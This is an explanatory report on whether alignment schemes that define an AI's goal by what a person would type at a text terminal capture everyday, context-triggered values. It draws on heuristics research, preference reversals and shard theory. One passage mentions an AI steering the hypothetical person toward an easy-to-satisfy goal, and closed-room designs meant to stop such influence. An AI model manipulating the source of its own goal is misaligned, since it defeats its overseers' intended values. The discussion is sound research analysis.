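# Whether a person at a text-only terminal reveals the values behind everyday decisions

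## Defining human values by what a person would type

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people want. One family of alignment proposals defines an AI's goal as whatever a single person, real or simulated, would write if given time to think in a closed room with a text terminal. In this report, any such scheme is a "terminal proposal". The room is a "text-only setting", a situation in which a person receives and sends only written text, with no other people, objects or consequences present.

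These proposals face an objection from psychology. People make many everyday decisions using simple rules and learned responses that operate only when a situation has certain features. Someone alone with a screen may never encounter those features, so what they type may leave out some of what they value.

### The trouble with writing values down

A programmer might try to state human values directly, without consulting a person, by writing a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation, illustrates a problem with this approach in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. It adapts a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In MIRI's version, Mickey writes the broom's program, with the utility function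 *U* = 1 if the cauldron is full and *U* = 0 if it is empty. The program estimates the expected score E[*U* | *a*] for each available action *a* and outputs one that scores relatively high. The arithmetic is correct, but *U* is 1 for a full cauldron whether the workshop is dry or flooded, so the broom's score doesn't fall if it keeps pouring.

Adding conditions helps less than one would expect. The essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until events fit a description. Its owner wants his mother out of a burning building. To keep the machine from blowing up the building to get her out, he adds that the building materials must not end up scattered over a large volume. She falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. She is outside the building, as he specified, but no human rescuer would have considered getting her out that way.

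The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a definition of a moral term has to "bottom out in the AI's programming language", and below that in machine operators and memory addresses. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on the book, pairs this passage with a dissent by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis thought that getting a machine to understand present-day ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, because a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need that understanding anyway. His point looks stronger now that language models discuss moral questions fluently. But a system can understand a value without having it as a goal, so its design also has to determine which of the many things it understands become its goals. For this, Davis suggested naming a collection of admirable dead people and instructing the AI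 to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of.

Davis's instruction names some people instead of listing values and leaves the AI to work out the rest, which makes it a rough case of indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The designer describes a procedure that would find the values and makes its result the AI's goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay on Bostrom's book, compares this to a mathematician who writes "let *n* be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which defines *n* exactly even though it is hard to compute. An AI could likewise act on its best estimate of a goal that it cannot compute, and improve the estimate as it learns.

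The most ambitious procedure for defining human values is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) argued that since such first-best solutions may be very difficult to implement, less ideal but easier ones deserve attention. Terminal proposals fit that description because they consult one person instead of all humanity, and use only what that person types.

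### Christiano's construction

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the best-known proposal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. This precision gave critics a definite proposal to examine. Christiano did not offer it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he said elsewhere that nobody would want to run an AI on the values as he laid them out.

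The construction starts with a real person in a closed room, called the "box", who reads incoming text and types replies. Somebody keeps a record, in which *x* is everything the person reads and *y* is everything the person types in reply.

The next step is to model the person. Countless programs turn *x* into *y*, including a useless one that simply stores *y* and prints it. The rule, as Christiano restated it in the 2015 forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, is to choose "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a Turing machine (an idealised computer) output a given result. The hope is that once the record is long enough, a program that works roughly as the person does will be shorter than any program that stores the answers. The shortest program would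 then also behave like the person on text the person never saw.

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) already noted a weakness in that hope. If a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour will consist essentially of that description, and the modeller will have learned nothing about the person alone. A similar problem arises if some agent with far greater resources is simulating the person. Both are exotic cases of a more ordinary difficulty, which is that a finite record does not determine which model produced it.

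The designer now detaches the model from the original room and connects it to a hypothetical one. *Superintelligence 21*, another post from the reading group, describes a virtual person there who has a large amount of computing power and can create virtual copies of himself. He could set the copies to work on separate parts of a question, or have them check one another. The definition only states what the result would be if somebody ran all this, so nobody has to run it, and the designer can specify abundant hardware and centuries of thinking time.

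In the last step, the modelled person reports a utility function, which the AI must maximise. Let *M*\* be the shortest program for which *M*\*(*x*) = *y*, and let *E* be the favourable environment. The AI's utility function *U* is whatever *M*\* eventually returns in *E*. Early discussion of the proposal also included a version in which the process returns a single number that the AI tries to raise. The modelled person would then have to work out, inside the hypothetical, how the world fares under the AI, and score the result.

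Bostrom discussed Christiano's proposal in *Superintelligence* as one way to give an AI a criterion of value that it can learn about from experience. *Superintelligence 21* lists two others. One, from the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has the AI treat people's words as evidence about the thing they are talking about. The other, Bostrom's own "Hail Mary", has the AI aim at whatever some other AI elsewhere in the universe values. An AI that learns about its criterion from experience might assign probabilities to possible worlds and, for each world, to candidate sets of values, then choose the action with the highest expected value. Under Christiano's criterion, every fact about the modelled person becomes evidence about the AI's own goal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reports that Bostrom called both his own solution and Christiano's "half-baked".

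The accounts differ on what the model must match, which matters for the objection. In Christiano's restatement, the model matches the person's inputs and outputs. In the reading group's summary of Bostrom, it has to match high-resolution data about a real human, which might include a brain scan. An emulation copies the working parts of a particular brain, so a faithful one would reproduce even responses that the person never showed in the room. A behavioural model is fitted only to inputs and outputs, so it isn't guaranteed to reproduce those responses.

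By 2015 the proposal had a nickname, "Paul-boxing", and someone asked on a forum whether it had a proper name. Christiano replied, apologising for never having named it. In *What is paul-boxing?* he separated two ideas that the 2012 post had combined. The first was the boxed person and the simplest model, which Bostrom had called the "crypt". Christiano thought later work had mostly superseded this idea, and added that "realistically the box part was never necessary". He thought the second idea was probably more important. It was to find out what someone wants by actually seeing what they would do in a favourable environment, which he called "explicit" extrapolation.

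Dropping the box means that the data no longer comes from a person in a closed room. The person may still do their thinking in one, since the favourable environment may also consist of a screen and a keyboard. Christiano later considered it a minor drawback that the 2012 version relied on the decisions of hypothetical humans very unlike any who exist, who might reach bad conclusions or at least different ones.

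### One file in, one file out

A more recent scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), also has a user at a terminal but relies very little on the record. A program generates a large file of random data, called the question, sends it to the user, and waits. The user has a day to think and then sends back one text file, called the answer. The AI's goal depends on what the user *would have written* if the question had contained something else, such as a request for a utility function that represents human values, so what the user actually writes hardly matters.

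One day is short for such a task, so the designer can chain the days together. The hypothetical user writes down the day's progress, and that text becomes the question in another hypothetical version of the same day. The second user has no memory of the first day, only the notes. The chain continues until an answer opens with an agreed phrase, followed by formal mathematics that the AI takes as its goal. The AI never has to interpret ordinary language.

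Leake and Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, gave a mathematical definition of "the same day with a different file". Their formula ranges over possible universes, each of them a computation, and over pairs of programs, *f* and *g*, within each universe. The program *f* splits a complete state of the world *w* into the file *b* and everything else, *τ*, so that *f*(*w*) = (*b*, *τ*). The program *g* assembles a world from a file and a remainder. A pair qualifies only if *f*(*g*(*b*′, *τ*)) = (*b*′, *τ*) for every possible file *b*′ of the same length as *b*, which means that the new file replaces the old one and the remainder stays the same. The counterfactual world is then *g*(*b*′, *τ*). Pairs get more weight if they are simple and run quickly, and if their counterfactual worlds share more of their past with the original.

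The formula then searches the future of that world for the user's answer. The answer carries a cryptographic signature, a long string computed from the answer's text and the counterfactual question, which helps the formula find the right file. Finally, the formula evaluates the answer as mathematics. In Leake and Persson's version, the result is a function that scores each of the AI's possible actions from 0 to 1. It serves as a utility function, but for actions rather than outcomes.

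### Why designers want the channel narrow

The formal version of QACI shows why someone would choose to know a person through text files. A file is a finite string of bits, so a mathematician can define the operation of replacing it with another string of the same length. The same can't be done for a dinner party, because the program *g* would have to change the food, the smell of the kitchen and the guests' expressions, and keep all of it consistent with the rest of the world. Text also simplifies Christiano's construction. A model either reproduces a text record or fails to, and the hypothetical environment only has to deliver characters, whereas a simulated house would have to deliver light, sound and other people.

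The second reason is that a closed room protects the person from interference, such as flattery or sales pitches. In QACI, the user's day also comes before the main AI starts, so the AI can predict the user but cannot influence them. A subtler worry about Christiano's version was that an AI whose goal depends on a hypothetical person's output might find a way of behaving that leads the person to output a goal that is easy to satisfy. One suggested defence was a process that takes no input from the AI and returns its result blind. A text terminal with a fixed opening message comes close to that.

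Limiting the user to text does not fully prevent errors. A critic of QACI imagined that, millions of rounds into the chain, a user drops a coffee cup on the keyboard and the AI then maximises whatever the stray characters mean. The reply was to put slight variations of each question to a thousand copies of the user and discard the garbled answers. This is easy to do because the answers are files, but it would be much harder to tell which of a thousand dinner parties had been disrupted by a similar accident.

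### Specimen and deliberator

The person at the terminal can serve as a *specimen* or a *deliberator*. A specimen makes choices and gives replies, and somebody else infers from this behaviour what the specimen is like. The specimen need not know what the exercise is for. A deliberator works out what is worth wanting and writes a definition of it. The deliberator's answer matters for its content, though it may also reveal something about the writer.

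Christiano's 2012 construction uses the person first as a subject to be recorded and then as a deliberator. It fits a model to the record of the person in the box, then has that model deliberate in the hypothetical environment. If the record failed to capture some part of the person, the modeled person who spends centuries reflecting on the good will lack that part.

QACI treats the user as a deliberator almost throughout. The random question and the real answer serve as coordinates that pick out one person in one place, and nobody proposes to learn the user's character from them. The AI may learn about the user by any means, including a brain scan. A comment in *What is paul-boxing?* goes further, arguing that designers should not specify values through a definition of a human mind or through language. They should use such weak descriptions only to point at value, with an edict such as "do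 whatever it is that people want" and a recommendation to ask people when the time comes.

### The objection in four premises

In an earlier online debate about value learning, the attempt to infer what people want so that an AI can act on it, one participant said that humans cannot reliably tell an AI what they value through a text channel, even with prompting. His opponent thought it could be easy if the system found cases where plausible interpretations of a person's values differ and asked about those. But the system would still be asking its questions through text.

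*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* comes closer to giving a reason for the doubt. Its author is less charitable when hungry, which suggests leaving hunger out of the model. But the capacity to go hungry also seems to be part of the empathy that ethical beliefs rest on, so leaving it out could be a mistake. The author also thinks best on a walk, or face down on a couch. On this view, every decision about which parts of a person's bodily life to include is a decision about what matters to ethics, even if it is treated as an engineering decision.

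One can turn the doubt into an argument with four premises.

1. Human decisions depend on heuristics that contexts trigger.
2. Some of these heuristics express values.
3. A text-only setting does not trigger them.
4. What the setting does not trigger, nobody can recover from the record.

The conclusion is that the resulting utility function omits part of what the person values.

A man might always wait at a shared table until everyone has food and then take the smallest piece, without ever having thought about it. The habit depends on a table, other people and a dish that might run out (premise 1). It is one of the ways he cares about others, and more than a tic picked up from his parents (premise 2). The closed room has no table (premise 3), and nothing he reads or types there would let anyone work out what he does at one (premise 4). A utility function derived from his typing therefore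 gives no weight to the habit or to whatever it protects.

The example makes each step look easier than it is. A defender of the terminal could say that many heuristics are mistakes the person would be glad to lose, and that a quiet room is a good place to lose them, which is close to what designers mean by a favourable environment. If the room suppressed only prejudice and temper, the man's typed answers would reflect his values better than his dinners do. The argument therefore works only if the same heuristics both express values, as in the second premise, and fail to operate at a terminal, as in the third. The third premise can also be challenged on factual grounds, since text can describe a dinner table and people weep over novels. Some responses may require the actual dish and the actual guests, while a good description may be enough to trigger others, and only evidence can show which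 are which.

The fourth premise means different things for the two roles. For a specimen, it is a claim about inference. A comment in *What is paul-boxing?* responds to the fear that a small error in modelling a mind would ruin the result. It argues that such an error leads to bad predictions, so observations of people quickly rule the model out. That is a good answer as long as the observations cover the situations in which the model errs. If a model is right about how a man behaves at the keyboard but wrong about how he behaves at dinner, a record taken in the closed room will never expose the error. An emulation built from a brain scan would avoid this problem, because the copy would include how he behaves at dinner whether or not anyone had observed it.

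If the man deliberates, the fourth premise is a claim about how well he knows himself. He may remember his dinners or reason his way to a principle that covers them, but whether people can do this reliably is a separate question. Emulating him perfectly doesn't settle it. The copy has all his habits, but when he writes a definition of the good at a terminal, any habits the terminal doesn't trigger will affect the definition only if he thinks of them.

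An omission would matter because the AI would optimise for the function that the procedure returns. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Even if the returned function, *U*′, is a reasonable approximation of the correct one, *U*, a world optimised for *U*′ may look extremely different from a world optimised for *U*. Mickey's function, for example, correctly valued a full cauldron but left out the state of the floor.

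The harm from omitting a value depends on what kind of definition the deliberator writes. If he lists the things he values and gives each a weight, anything he forgets gets a weight of zero, and the AI will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in something he listed. If he instead writes that people should go on living in ways they can choose and revise, and that the AI should ask them when in doubt, he may protect table manners without ever having thought of them.

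## Context-dependent heuristics: values or mistakes?

A woman on her way to work sees a small boy crying alone on a station platform. She learns that he can't find his father and waits with him until the father turns up, even though this makes her miss her train. That evening she opens a letter from a charity that treats sick children abroad, reads a few lines and drops it in the recycling, although a donation would have been a smaller sacrifice than missing the train.

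Her day fits the premise that contexts trigger people's decisions, but it is less clear what she values. She may care about children everywhere but fail to act on that when she can't see them. Or she may care about whoever is in front of her in a way she doesn't care about strangers abroad. The difference matters to the objection to terminal proposals, because if her kindness on the platform is only a crude stand-in for a general concern she could type out, a utility function derived from her typing loses nothing by leaving the platform out.

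### Take-the-best

The objection is about context-dependent heuristics, the simple rules and learned responses that only certain situations trigger. The psychologists Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer belong to a research group that describes such rules precisely enough to run them as computer programs. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000), the two call the mind's collection of specialised rules the "adaptive toolbox", by analogy with a mechanic who picks a particular tool for each job.

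The group's best-known rule is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) explains it with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know can go by cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the major league. A cue's validity is the proportion of pairs in which the city with the feature has more inhabitants, counting only pairs where the other city lacks it. For the soccer team, it is 0.87.

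If a person using take-the-best recognises only one of the two cities, they pick it. If they recognise both, they go through the cues in order of validity, highest first, until they find a cue that only one city has. They pick that city and ignore everything else they know. If they run out of cues, they guess.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
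| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Major-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity train line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

The first four cues don't separate the cities. The fifth does, so the person correctly picks Hamburg and never considers the licence plates, which favour Cologne. Someone who counted the features instead would find five for each city and have to guess. Counting can also give the opposite answer to take-the-best. In a made-up example from Gigerenzer and Goldstein, city *a* scores two points and city *b* scores three, but take-the-best picks *a* because it has the best cue, and no number of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one.

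Ignoring information in this way often doesn't lead to more errors. Todd and Gigerenzer report that across 20 sets of real-world data, take-the-best was correct on 71% of cases it had not been fitted to, compared with 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method for combining cues. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while regression used all of them, an average of 7.7.

The situation affects which cue settles such a decision, since a different pair of cities might differ on the soccer team or include an unfamiliar one. It also affects whether the person uses take-the-best at all. Todd and Gigerenzer found signs of the rule in laboratory tasks where people had to look up cues, especially under time pressure, though many participants seemed to do something more complicated. They acknowledged that they had not yet addressed how a mind selects a heuristic from the toolbox.

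One answer is that people learn which rule earns them more. In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) reanalysed an experiment in which 24 participants repeatedly judged which of two company shares would do better. A correct answer earned 7 pence, and each of six cues cost a penny to look up. Anyone who bought all six could keep at most a penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average, so participants had good reason to be frugal from the start. Yet on average they initially leaned slightly towards adding up the evidence, by 59 to 41. The original experimenters judged that, by the end, 11 were probably using take-the-best and 9 were weighing the evidence.

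In Rieskamp's model, each strategy *i* has a strength *q*(*i*), and a person selects it with probability *q*(*i*) / Σ*q*(*j*), its share of the total strength. The money a strategy earns is added to its strength. With the average starting values, take-the-best has a strength of about 52 and weighing the evidence about 74. Ignoring the cost of the cues, four correct answers with take-the-best at 7 pence each raise its strength to about 80 and make it the more likely choice. As Rieskamp points out, nobody observes a strategy directly. Researchers infer it from what people look up and choose, and a model with no separate strategies might fit the data equally well.

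The evidence reasonably supports the premise that features of a situation, together with a person's history in similar ones, determine which rule they use. But these experiments can't show that any of the rules express values, because people were guessing facts, such as a city's population, that don't depend on the rule used. Todd and Gigerenzer distinguish the inferences they study, which can be checked against correct answers, from preferences, such as those between job candidates. Other researchers studying preferences could judge a rule only by how well it matched a formula that weighs all the considerations.

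They do suggest how a simple rule might be more than a shortcut. People regard love and true friendship as beyond price, so there is no common currency for weighing them against things for sale, and a person may do best to decide on one good reason. Someone who won't consider an offer of money to betray a friend is ignoring most of the available information, as a user of the take-the-best heuristic does. In this case, refusing to weigh the money seems to be part of valuing the friend.

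### The same two bets, ranked both ways

Preferences between gambles are a convenient way to test whether people have a fixed ranking of options that they use their rules to apply. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one.

- The safer bet offers a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1.
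- The long shot offers a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The two bets have almost equal expected values, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked participants which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they showed the bets one at a time and asked participants for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. If both answers came from a single ranking, people would ask more for the bet they had chosen.

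Of 173 male students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Across the six pairs, students who chose the safer bet then priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time.

That experiment used imaginary money. In another, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made every choice and set every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same effect in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

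Their explanation is that people use different procedures for the two questions. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and lowers it to account for the risk. The safer bet's $4 win is already about the right price, but the long shot's $16 is far too high, and people don't lower it enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A third experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The ratio between the two possible wins was related to which bet people priced higher (a correlation of 0.55) but had almost no relation to which they chose (−0.03). The amounts people could lose affected choices but not prices.

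Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed part of an interview with a student who had made such a reversal. He had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600, but valued the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. Lichtenstein showed him how this could lose him points. He would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet, which he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. He saw the problem at once and agreed that he might change something, but when they went through his answers one by one, he found none that he wanted to change. He thought that lowering the price of the long shot to 399 would make him look rational, but the bet was worth more to him than that.

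He justified the price with arithmetic, saying that he had about a one-in-three chance of winning and that 550 is about a third of 1,600. He defended the choice by saying that he might just like a sure thing. The price sounds like an estimate that he could have got wrong, and the choice more like a report of what he wants. But he stood by both, so even with this promising clue an observer can't tell which answer to discard.

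Both questions would fit on a screen, and people gave conflicting answers to them even though the people present, the room and the stakes stayed the same. This is an example of what economists call choice with frames. It is awkward for someone designing a terminal proposal, because a typed record can contain two incompatible rankings even when no relevant information is missing.

### Stable, constructed or contextual

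Economists have traditionally explained inconsistent behaviour by holding preferences fixed and looking for something else that varies. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. They attributed differences in behaviour to prices and incomes, counting the time and effort of gathering information and deciding as part of the price. On this view, a heuristic is a way to serve an unchanging taste with less time and effort, and the woman on the platform has a single concern for children's welfare that takes more effort to act on when she receives the letter. She can see that the boy needs help and that he gets it, but she would have to find out whether the charity is honest and whether its treatments work.

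According to the economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people facing an unfamiliar task act on impulse at first. With practice, feedback and real stakes, their choices settle into a consistent pattern, which Plott took to reveal preferences they had all along. The investors in Rieskamp's reanalysis also needed feedback, and the reversals in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments were less frequent when people played for money and had been told to reconsider. If Plott is right, people in the terminal room need plenty of practice, and much of what the room suppresses is error anyway.

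Some versions of this view attribute the variation to shifts in people's attention. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a critical essay, describes a model in which someone chooses between two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of two events occurs. The first pays 200 or −200, and the second pays −500 or 500. The person values the payoffs the same way every day, but picks the first gamble when thinking mostly about the first event and the second gamble when thinking mostly about the second.

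Random noise of this kind would produce reversals in both directions, though, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's were overwhelmingly in one direction. To explain them, a believer in stable preferences needs a systematic bias and a way to tell which of the two answers it distorts. Practice doesn't obviously provide a way to tell. A trader who kept losing 149 points would soon become consistent, but he could stop the losses either by cutting his price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safer bet. This counts as *discovering* a preference only if one of the two corrections was already the right one before he made it. Stigler and Becker's version is also weak because an economist can nearly always find some hidden cost to account for a difference in behaviour.

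Paul Slovic drew the opposite conclusion from reversals. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he argued that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, in a way that depends on the question. His best evidence is the pattern in the 49 pairs, where changing the size of a prize altered people's prices but not their choices. If his account fits the charity letter, there may have been no fact about how much sick children abroad mattered to the woman before she opened it. She might have given generously if a friend had asked her over lunch, and that answer would have been just as much hers as her response to the letter.

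The main difficulty is that people have to construct preferences out of something. No form of question will get many people to prefer losing $2 to winning $16, and psychologists have found a general factor of risk preference across people's varied answers about risk. Lichtenstein and Slovic also matched the expected values of their bets, which left as much room as possible for the form of the question to affect people's answers. Construction may explain close calls between unfamiliar options much better than it explains a parent's love for a child.

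If Slovic's account held everywhere, it would also be a problem for both sides of the argument about terminals. A closed room couldn't omit a preference that didn't exist until somebody asked for it, but the designers would be optimising the world for a preference that their own question had helped to create.

Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), treats values themselves as context-dependent. A shard is a piece of learned mental processing that becomes active in situations resembling those where reward strengthened it in the past. When a baby tastes juice, the reward strengthens whatever led up to the taste, such as reaching for a cup in view. As the child learns more about the world, the same shard starts to influence plans for getting juice that is out of sight. An adult has a great many shards,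 which push toward different plans, and according to the theory these shards are the adult's values.

Turner and Pope apply this to the pattern in the woman's day. People learn to comfort children face to face, where a smile or a hug follows, so the resulting shards are much more active near a visible child than in front of a page of print. This explains why she feels she cares about helping the boy but is unmoved by the letter, without assuming that she secretly ranks the two. Rieskamp's model has a similar small-scale mechanism, in which strategies grow stronger when they succeed. But the model concerns guesses about shares, so it makes the mechanism plausible without showing that values form that way.

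Shard theory counts too many responses as values. Reward also builds a habit of checking one's phone. Turner and Pope can reply that a shard influences plans while a mere reflex doesn't, which excludes some tics but not smoking. A smoker plans his evening around buying cigarettes and may wish that he didn't, so we need a standard beyond reward to decide whether smoking is one of his values. Shard theory also doesn't imply that text leaves the relevant shards inactive. If a shard can respond to an imagined cup of juice, a written scene set on a platform may activate the woman's concern at least in part.

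### One pattern of behaviour, several goals

Observing the woman for longer would not settle which account of her is right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents its goal, and a planner *p*, which represents how it pursues goals, well or badly. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer can see at most π, and many pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same π.

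Her two decisions can serve as an example. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to her, that relieving a child she cares about is worth 1, and that the time or money she gives up by helping is worth 0.2. The table shows what helping would be worth under three assumptions about her goal, each paired with a matching planner.

| Helping the boy | Answering the letter | How she pursues the goal | What she does |
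|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Takes the better option if the child is in sight, otherwise does nothing | Helps the boy, ignores the letter |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | Always takes the better option | Helps the boy, ignores the letter |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | Always takes the *worse* option | Helps the boy, ignores the letter |

In the top row she values both children equally but overlooks those she can't see. In the middle row she cares only about the child in front of her and acts on that perfectly. In the bottom row her values are the reverse of those in the middle row, and she fails at everything she wants to do. No one would believe this last explanation, but it fits her behaviour exactly as well as the other two.

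More data would not solve this problem. The middle and bottom rows will agree however many platforms and letters an observer adds, because reversing both the goal and the planner always gives the same policy. Even a perfect emulation would give only the complete policy π. A brain scan would add evidence about how she reaches her decisions, but someone would still have to say which parts of the process are her goal. Turchin and Denkenberger make a related complaint in *Literature Review*, a survey of alignment researchers' writing on human values, that people rather arbitrarily call some parts of the mind "values", to be preserved, and others "biases" or "knowledge", which anyone may freely change.

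Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest pair of goal and planner that fits the behaviour, as scientists prefer simple theories, isn't enough to identify a person's goals. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair could be. One gives the agent the goal of doing whatever it in fact does, with a flawless planner. Another has no goal and a planner that just produces the behaviour. The true description of a person, with real aims and many human failings, is likely to be more complicated than either.

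Christiano's construction avoids this result in its original form, because it uses simplicity only to find the model and leaves the modelled person to define the goal. But then the woman herself must separate her values from her mistakes at a keyboard, and she faces the same three rows.

Breaking the tie requires an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Armstrong calls this a "normative assumption" and suggests that feelings of regret are evidence of a person's true reward. If the woman lies awake thinking about the letter, that favours the top row of the table, and if she sleeps soundly, that favours the middle one. Turchin and Denkenberger object that a disorder could make someone regret every choice, which would make their regret uninformative. A more ordinary difficulty is that regret also depends on context. The woman might feel none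 until a news report showed her the hospital ward.

### When a triggered response belongs in the utility function

The woman learns from the boy's crying that a child needs help, and the crying also moves her to help him. She can be wrong about the need, since he might be crying over a dropped ice cream with his father two steps away. To the extent that she relies on the crying as evidence, her response is like a guess about Hamburg and Cologne, and a designer should want an AI to use better evidence. But she can learn about need just as well from the charity's letter. If she believes every word of it and knows that her money would do more good abroad than half an hour spent with the boy, yet still helps him and throws the letter away, missing facts don't explain why she responds to one and not the other. One then has to decide whether to count that difference as part of what she values.

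One view is that the difference is a mistake. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gives the classic argument that distance makes no moral difference to our duty to prevent suffering. The woman might well agree if someone put it to her. Few people would defend "I could hear him" as a reason why one child matters more than another. On this view, when she types in the closed room, away from the crying and the trains, that all children matter equally, the resulting utility function is better than her conduct. The crying was useful because it drew her attention to something she cares about, and the function needs to include only the thing she cares about.

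The opposite verdict is that she values being moved by the person in front of her. After plenty of reflection, she may think that someone who can walk past a crying child because they calculate that helping a hospital elsewhere would do more good has lost something. She may believe that the boy has a claim on *her* because she is there, without believing that he matters more than other children.

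An AI would behave very differently under the two verdicts. If her function contains only children's welfare, the AI could send a machine to comfort the boy, let her catch her train, and put the time saved towards the hospital. Every child would be at least as well off, so nothing is lost by that measure. If the second verdict is right, the AI has taken away something she would have chosen to do. She may never have thought to mention it at the terminal, because there was no crying child there to prompt her.

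A common way to choose between the verdicts is to ask what she would want if she reasoned perfectly, with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised economists who use this method, accepting that people are inconsistent but still wanting to satisfy the preferences they would have without their errors. In their view, this pictures each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and psychology gives little reason to believe that such an agent exists. Flawless reasoning can correct false beliefs and invalid steps, but it wouldn't necessarily make someone's desires the same in every context. The woman could reason perfectly and still be moved by the boy and not by the letter.

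This removes one argument for calling these heuristics mistakes, but it doesn't establish that they are values. A response that survives perfect reasoning isn't a reasoning error, but we can still reject it on moral grounds. A man who warms only to people of his own race might commit no error of logic, yet hardly anyone would want his utility function to preserve that response. The argument also applies to critics of the terminal who imagine a true self that the closed room fails to reach. If there is no inner rational agent, they have to object instead that the designers give one context authority over all the others and owe a reason for doing so.

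A more modest claim is still defensible. A triggered response plausibly expresses a value, and belongs in the utility function, if the person knows what triggers it, isn't relying on a false belief, and would still want to keep it. The smoker's craving fails that test, and so does the student's price for the long shot if he decides that he misjudged the odds. The woman's response to the boy could pass, but whether she would want to keep it may depend on where she is asked. On the platform, with the father thanking her, she may think that helping was the best thing she did all week. At a keyboard a month later, with the hospital's figures on the screen, she may attribute it to sentiment and decide to answer the next letter instead.

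## Risk and appetite: choosing from a description and from experience

The woman on the platform responded to another person, and a closed room has no other people in it. But the third premise of the objection, that a text-only setting fails to trigger some of the heuristics people use, also applies to decisions that affect only the chooser, such as whether to take a gamble or what to eat. These decisions are a good first test of the premise, because if people make them differently from text, the absence of other people can't be the whole explanation.

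### The same gamble, read or sampled

A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterward. The doctor knows the same figure but has also watched many children go home well. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) suggested that parents and doctors may disagree partly for this reason. The description-experience gap is psychologists' term for the difference between choices based on stated odds and choices based on observed outcomes.

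To measure it, Hertwig and colleagues put 100 students in Haifa in front of computers. Half of them read descriptions of gambles. The other half saw two buttons and could click either one as often as they liked. Each click showed one random outcome from that button's gamble. These practice draws paid nothing. When these students felt ready, they chose a button to play for real. Both groups earned 2 cents for each point they won.

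In one problem, students chose between an 80% chance of 4 points (otherwise nothing) and 3 points for certain. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure 3. The table shows what the 25 students in each group chose.

| How they learned the odds | Took the gamble | Took the sure 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Read them | 36% | 64% |
| Drew samples | 88% | 12% |

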